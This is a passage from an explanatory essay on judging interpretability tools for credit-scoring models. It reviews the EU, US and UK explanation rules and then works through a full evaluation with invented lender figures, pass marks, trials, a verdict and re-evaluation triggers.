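Article 13 covers what the developer of such a system must provide to the organisation that uses it. In Górski's summary, this means the tools and knowledge needed to interpret the output. That is close to Leslie's question about whether a tool gives its users the resources to judge well. A SHAP chart alone would do this poorly, because the officer also needs to know which reference the chart uses, how faithful the chart is and for which applicants the model is unreliable. Article 13 gives the applicant no right to an explanation.

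Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. No attribution or counterfactual describes the system's role, because that role depends on whether the score alone determined the decision, whether the officer could override it and what else the officer considered. The tool can help explain the main elements if the officer followed the model. If the officer doubted the score and refused the application because of something in a bank statement, even a perfect explanation of the score would omit the main element of the decision.

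In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of the organisations involved. Article 13 is one of the requirements, so it will apply to credit models from December 2027.

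Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amending regulation does not change its wording or its date. The general date of application remains 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. Article 86 therefore already applies, at least formally.

It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, for two reasons. First, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. The second reason is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to the operators of older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly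 after the high-risk rules take effect. Every credit model in use today counts as an older system. Read literally, the provision means that Article 86 applies to no systems until December 2027.

The exemption could also last well beyond that date. According to the regulation's preamble, a developer that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A lender could therefore buy an old model in 2029 that is still exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency's risk model, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

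Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive provides its own right to an explanation. That seems correct for most consumer loans but too broad, since the directive does not cover mortgages. If an officer uses a score but exercises real judgment in deciding on a mortgage, the GDPR right may not apply either, and Article 86 could provide a right to an explanation once it takes practical effect.

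### Principal reasons in the United States

American law requires a shorter explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request these. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The duty covers refusals by people as well as by models, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer confirm the score.

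Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the wording of the rules and the purposes of the legislation require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A notice that gives debt as the reason when the postcode lowered the score most therefore breaks the rule, even if debt sounds plausible.

Attributions suit this format because a lender can rank them and list the largest, as in the procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. But the ranking depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants, and may also use other methods. Two honest lenders with the same model could therefore give the same person different reasons and both comply.

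A counterfactual fits less naturally, because "With £5,000 more income you would have got the loan" names a factor that could have changed the result but does not show that it was one of the principal ones. The lender also has no duty to offer such advice. Under the commentary, a notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore be lawful without telling the applicant what would have been enough or why the factor is a good reason for refusing.

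In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a circular that lenders cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by claiming that their technology is too opaque to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample list of reasons if that item did not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The underlying duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which make no exception for models that are hard to explain, so it does not depend on either circular.

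### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the rules on automated decisions. The old rule prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applied, such as the person's consent. The Act generally permits these decisions but keeps tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes such a decision must give people information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

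These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An officer clicking "confirm" without being able to assess the score is unlikely to count as such involvement. A tool that helps the officer judge the case makes their involvement more meaningful, so the safeguards may no longer apply. The applicant might then get a better decision but have a weaker claim to an explanation of it. A lender that takes justification seriously would offer the same explanation whether or not the safeguards apply.

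An attribution would be useful information about the decision, and a counterfactual might indicate what to contest, but the lender still has to provide a way to contest it. The UK GDPR also retains the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. British courts may consider the ruling in CK's case when they interpret that right, but they do not have to follow it.

The Act also affects guidance that many British organisations use. After the Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO marked its joint guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, which Leslie and Briggs summarised, as under review and subject to change, but did not withdraw it. The guidance's advice on testing tools and talking to affected people does not depend on the old wording of the law, though organisations should check its statements about legal duties against the Act. An interpretability tool helps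 mainly with one type of explanation in the guidance, the reasons for a decision.

### How much "explanation" includes

The EU's Court of Justice has now found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the regulation demands, and the court rejected the narrowest reading, which gives people only a right to know that an automated system is in use and roughly how it works. Supporters of that reading point out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

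Some national courts had required companies to explain their systems only in general terms. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only aggregate weights, which describe how much each factor matters across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the ruling in CK's case, because a model's general pattern may not hold for the applicant who asks for an explanation.

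Górski, whose article does not discuss that ruling, defends a much broader reading in which an explanation must include a legal justification of the decision. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because lenders can comply on paper while telling consumers nothing they can use. He offers several arguments:

- The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic, so a description of the algorithm cannot be enough.
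- Consumers have a right to respond to the assessment, and they need arguments to do so.
- European guidelines on automated decisions ask companies to say why they consider the data they use pertinent, which goes beyond describing how they use them.

The argument about responding is the strongest, since the Court of Justice also held that people cannot contest a decision properly unless they understand the reasons that led to it. But the court drew a narrower conclusion than Górski does. It required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it used CK's data, but not to show that socio-demographic data are good evidence of whether someone will pay a phone bill. The court cited the guidelines Górski relies on for the point that companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision.

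Górski's reading is therefore a plausible extension of the law beyond what courts have decided. Judges applying it would also have to decide how good a lender's reasons must be before they count as an explanation, a difficult question that the present test largely avoids.

Other rules can require a lender to justify the information it uses, whether or not the right to an explanation includes a justification. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. If an explanation reveals that an applicant's postcode lowered the score, the applicant can ask how a postcode meets that standard, and the lender has to defend its use. But the applicant can raise the question only if the explanation mentions the postcode.

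## A full evaluation, from requirements to verdict

None of these laws sets a pass mark for an interpretability tool, so a lender has to choose its own. The evaluation below uses the lender from the running example, whose figures are all invented.

### What officers must be able to say

The lender receives 200,000 applications for personal loans a year. Its model scores 60,000 of them below 0.50, and an officer confirms or overrides each of these refusals. A wrongful refusal can push an applicant towards more expensive credit, and a wrongful approval can leave an applicant with repayments they can't afford. Officers currently see only the score. A supplier offers a SHAP tool that lists the two facts that lowered the score most, and the lender wants to show this list to officers and print it in refusal letters.

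Leslie expects implementers to assess the reasoning behind an output critically, explain it in everyday language and weigh it against the person's circumstances. To make these abilities testable, the evaluators write down what an officer should be able to say truthfully to a refused applicant, and what has to support each sentence:

| Sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| "Our file says you owe £12,000." | Case file |
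| "Your debt and income lowered your score, compared with our reference applicant." | Tool |
| "I checked whether the score makes sense for you and considered what it left out." | Officer, with help from the tool |
| "With less debt and nothing else changed, you would (or would not) have got the loan." | Tool, according to the supplier |
| "People with finances like yours miss payments more often." | Validation records |
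| "We refuse scores below 0.50 because..." | Credit policy |
| "This person can review the decision." | Lender's procedures |

The supplier's claim about less debt is doubtful because attributions alone can't settle it. The lender could reject the claim now, but it still needs to test what applicants conclude from the list.

### Pass marks before results

The evaluators set the pass marks before they run any tests, because a result of 52% can seem respectable to someone who has already paid for the tool, even if the pass mark should be 80%.

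The lender sets the pass marks partly by counting the people affected. If 2% of the lists name a fact that did not lower the score, 1,200 people a year get a false reason, and the lender decides it could not defend more than that. No formula produces the 2% limit, so the lender records its reasons for choosing it. It also sets a minimum mark for each group of applicants.

The tests need checking too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling their values, then checked whether common quality measures rated the undamaged versions better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time on average. Infidelity, which they calculated using small random changes to the inputs, rated the undamaged explanation better than the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for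 concentrating on a few features rated the undamaged version better only about a third of the time. A technician can run the same check on the lender's model before choosing a measure.

For this tool, the lender chooses a test that matches what the officer will say. The technician resets each listed fact to its reference value and checks that the score rises.

### The results

| Who or what | Test | Pass mark | Result | Worst-served group |
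|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Every listed fact did lower the score | 98%, and 95% in each group | 99.1% | Self-employed applicants: 96.5% |
| Officers | Follow correct advice | No fall of more than 3 points, overall or in any group | 88% → 89% | Self-employed applicants' cases: 86% → 85% |
| Officers | Override wrong advice | Rise of at least 5 points, overall and in each group | 35% → 46% | Self-employed applicants' cases: 30% → 37% |
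| Applicants | Find a wrong figure in the file | 80%, and 70% in each group | 52% | People who find official letters hard: 25% |
| Applicants | Say whether less debt alone, or more income alone, would have been enough | 80%, and 70% in each group | 34% | People who find official letters hard: 20% |

The technician tested the lists for all 60,000 low scores from the previous year. The tool passed, but 540 lists included a fact that had not lowered the score. Since the test is automatic, the lender can run it on every new list and withhold any list that fails.

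Ninety officers took part in the trial, each judging 60 closed cases with known outcomes. The evaluators randomly assigned 30 officers to see the score alone, 30 to see the real lists as well, and 30 to see shuffled lists. The model was wrong in a third of the cases, more often than in normal work, so that the trial would include enough mistakes. Officers with the real lists overrode 46% of the wrong advice, compared with 35% for the score alone and 36% for shuffled lists. The 11-point gain over the score alone has a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 19 points, accounting for each officer having judged many cases. The content of the lists therefore seems to have helped.

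The applicants' test used 300 people with incomes and education similar to those of the people the lender refuses. Each received a description of their supposed finances and a letter containing the tool's list, which was based on a file with one wrong figure. Only 156 found the error, because the letter mentioned "level of debt" but not the amount. Two yes-or-no questions asked about the effect of having less debt and more income. Both were answered correctly by 102 people, compared with the 75 or so expected from guessing. Yet 243 said they had understood the letter.

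The tool has therefore passed for officers and failed for applicants. Averaging the results would hide the failure. The mean of the tool's 99%, the officers' 89% for following correct advice and the applicants' 52% for finding the error is 80%, which equals the pass mark for applicants.

A good result for one link can't make up for a bad one elsewhere, because each does a different job. A more faithful list would not help an applicant find a wrong figure that the letter leaves out. A very clear letter based on an unfaithful tool would only make a false reason more convincing. The officers' better judgement does prevent some wrongful refusals. But even with the tool, officers missed 54% of the model's mistakes, and the applicants in those cases need a letter that helps them object.

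### Choosing a verdict

The lender has five options:

| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The tool passes every test, for every group |
| Accept for limited uses | The tool passes for some users or cases, and the lender can restrict it to them |
| Add other evidence | The lender can supply what the tool lacks, and the combination passes |
| Replace the model with an interpretable one | A readable model predicts nearly as well, or extra evidence cannot fill the gaps |
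| Do not deploy | No available combination lets officers justify the decisions |

The lender accepts the tool for officers' screens only. It then writes a new letter that states the figures in the file and gives the results of rerunning the model with less debt, with more income and with both. A new group of 300 people does much better, with 87% finding the error and 82% answering both what-if questions correctly. Among people who find official letters hard, the rates are 75% and 60%, so the new letter still fails for them on the what-if questions. The lender could have officers phone these applicants, but it would have to test the calls before relying on them.

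Even if the tool is restricted to officers' screens, the rerun results should appear next to the list, because officers will probably read the list out to applicants who phone to ask about a refusal.

### Replacing the model

The lender now has to maintain a model, a tool, an automatic check and a set of reruns. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using a model that people can read, which would avoid most of this work. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. With a readable model, officers can also see which facts the score left out.

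Rudin adds that complicated systems make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates to COMPAS.

#### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On records with meaningful features, such as income and debt, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

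*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The argument holds only if simple functions can approximate the complex ones closely enough, and it may not apply when there is little noise. Loan repayment is probably noisy, since people lose jobs or fall ill in ways no application could predict.

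The evidence for calling the trade-off a myth is mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Selbæk and Hammer found that interpretable models performed worse on average across their 13 real datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Opaque models averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883.

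Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position. They built a predictor from SHAP explanations alone, and it reached 0.895, almost matching the additive model. A lender could therefore keep the opaque model's accuracy and still show people nearly as much as the additive model would. But Selbæk and Hammer attribute what the predictor misses to interactions between features, such as the combined effect of an applicant's income and debt. An additive model has no interactions, so its list of contributions is complete. Selbæk and Hammer accept that accuracy figures don't settle questions about recourse or contestability.

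Credit data has sometimes shown a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles (combinations of many models) gained 3 to 5 AUC points. That benchmark predates several of today's readable methods. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes one whose points a person can add up by hand, and reports minimal loss of performance in many cases.

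A less drastic compromise is to keep the opaque model but constrain it so that, for example, missed payments can never raise an applicant's score. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested such constraints on five credit datasets. The constraints lowered AUC by at most about 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large datasets. The model would still be opaque, but officers could rule out some absurd reasons for its decisions.

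#### What it takes to build one

A model that experts call interpretable can still be hard to read. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that additive models often learn curves too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. It was about as accurate as standard additive models on most of the six datasets. On bicycle rentals, where features interact strongly, its typical error was 66, compared with about 100 for the additive models and 49 for the best model with unrestricted pairs of features.

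Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will default, no method was reliably best, so a lender should try several. The methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin describes one such search as minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

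If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. To choose λ, the lender has to state how much accuracy it would give up for a shorter model.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The lender can do this voluntarily. Suppose it builds a scorecard and finds that, at the same approval rate, 5.1% of approved borrowers would default, compared with 5.0% under the opaque model. With 140,000 approvals a year, the scorecard would lead to 140 more defaults. Replacing the opaque model then looks better, since the lender would no longer need the tool or most of the checks. If the gap were two percentage points, there would be 2,800 more defaults,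 which would hurt borrowers as well as the lender. Keeping the opaque model would then be easier to defend.

Either way, letters based on the scorecard have to pass the same test with applicants. A table of points might confuse the people who struggled with the earlier letters.

### Recording the verdict

UK guidance recommends documenting results like these in an assurance case, a format from safety engineering that connects a claim to evidence through an explicit argument. The claim here would be that officers judge refusals better with the tool than with the score alone. The argument is that the lists contain facts that actually lowered the score, and that officers who see them catch more mistakes without rejecting more good advice. The evidence is the reruns and the officers' trial. The lender cannot write a sound assurance case for putting the lists in letters, and it should record this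 in the document.

An assurance case argues that a system has some property, but it does not record who decided what to do about it. Brandes proposes ten questions that the record of a decision should answer. People tend to read words such as "accepted" too broadly, and an officer who hears that the lender has approved the tool may assume that it is fine to quote the list to applicants. For the lender's verdict, the record might say:

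| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The supplier claimed that the tool gives officers and applicants enough information |
| Why was this unsettled? | Officers did well with it and applicants did badly |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The reports of all five tests, including the failures |
| Who decided? | The credit risk committee |
| Under what rule, and how did they apply it? | Each use must meet marks set on 2 March, and the letters did not |
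| What is the result, where does it apply and for how long? | Officers may use the tool for personal loans for 12 months |
| What does the result not establish? | That the lists are fit for letters, that the model is fair or that any particular refusal is right |
| What must stay true? | The model, reference applicant and screen stay the same, and the mix of applicants is similar |
| Can someone work out the decision again? | The reruns are repeatable, but the officers' trial is not exactly repeatable |
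| Where and on what grounds can people challenge it? | Officers and debt advisers can send the committee cases in which a list was false or misleading |

A record can have every field filled in and still be inadequate. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 of them did not say why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. Readers cannot tell from a well-written record alone whether it is false, so someone outside the evaluation team should compare it with the test logs. If the record is honest but the committee misapplied its rule, a reader can find the mistake by reapplying the rule to the evidence.

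### When to evaluate again

The answer about what must stay true tells the lender when its verdict lapses. Not every change requires a full evaluation:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model, or changes the tool's settings or reference applicant | The reruns, and the officers' trial if the reasons change much |
| The lender moves the 0.50 threshold | The what-if results and the applicants' test |
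| Different kinds of people apply | The reruns and error rates for each group |
| Officers get a new screen or new training | The officers' trial |
| Someone rewrites the letter | The applicants' test |

The ICO asks organisations to record each model update, what changed and how it affects the outputs. To do this, the lender can keep 1,000 old files and compare the reasons before and after each update. It might repeat the officers' trial if the leading reason changes in more than 5% of the files.

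A change in the applicants can invalidate the verdict even if the model and the tool stay the same. Self-employed people received 10% of the low scores in the evaluation, and their lists were correct 96.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for everyone else. If their share rose to half, the overall figure would fall to 97.9%, just below the pass mark.

The 12-month limit is useful for slower changes that nobody reports. For example, officers may gradually stop reading the lists. The lender would see this only by tracking how often they override the model and checking a sample of those cases.
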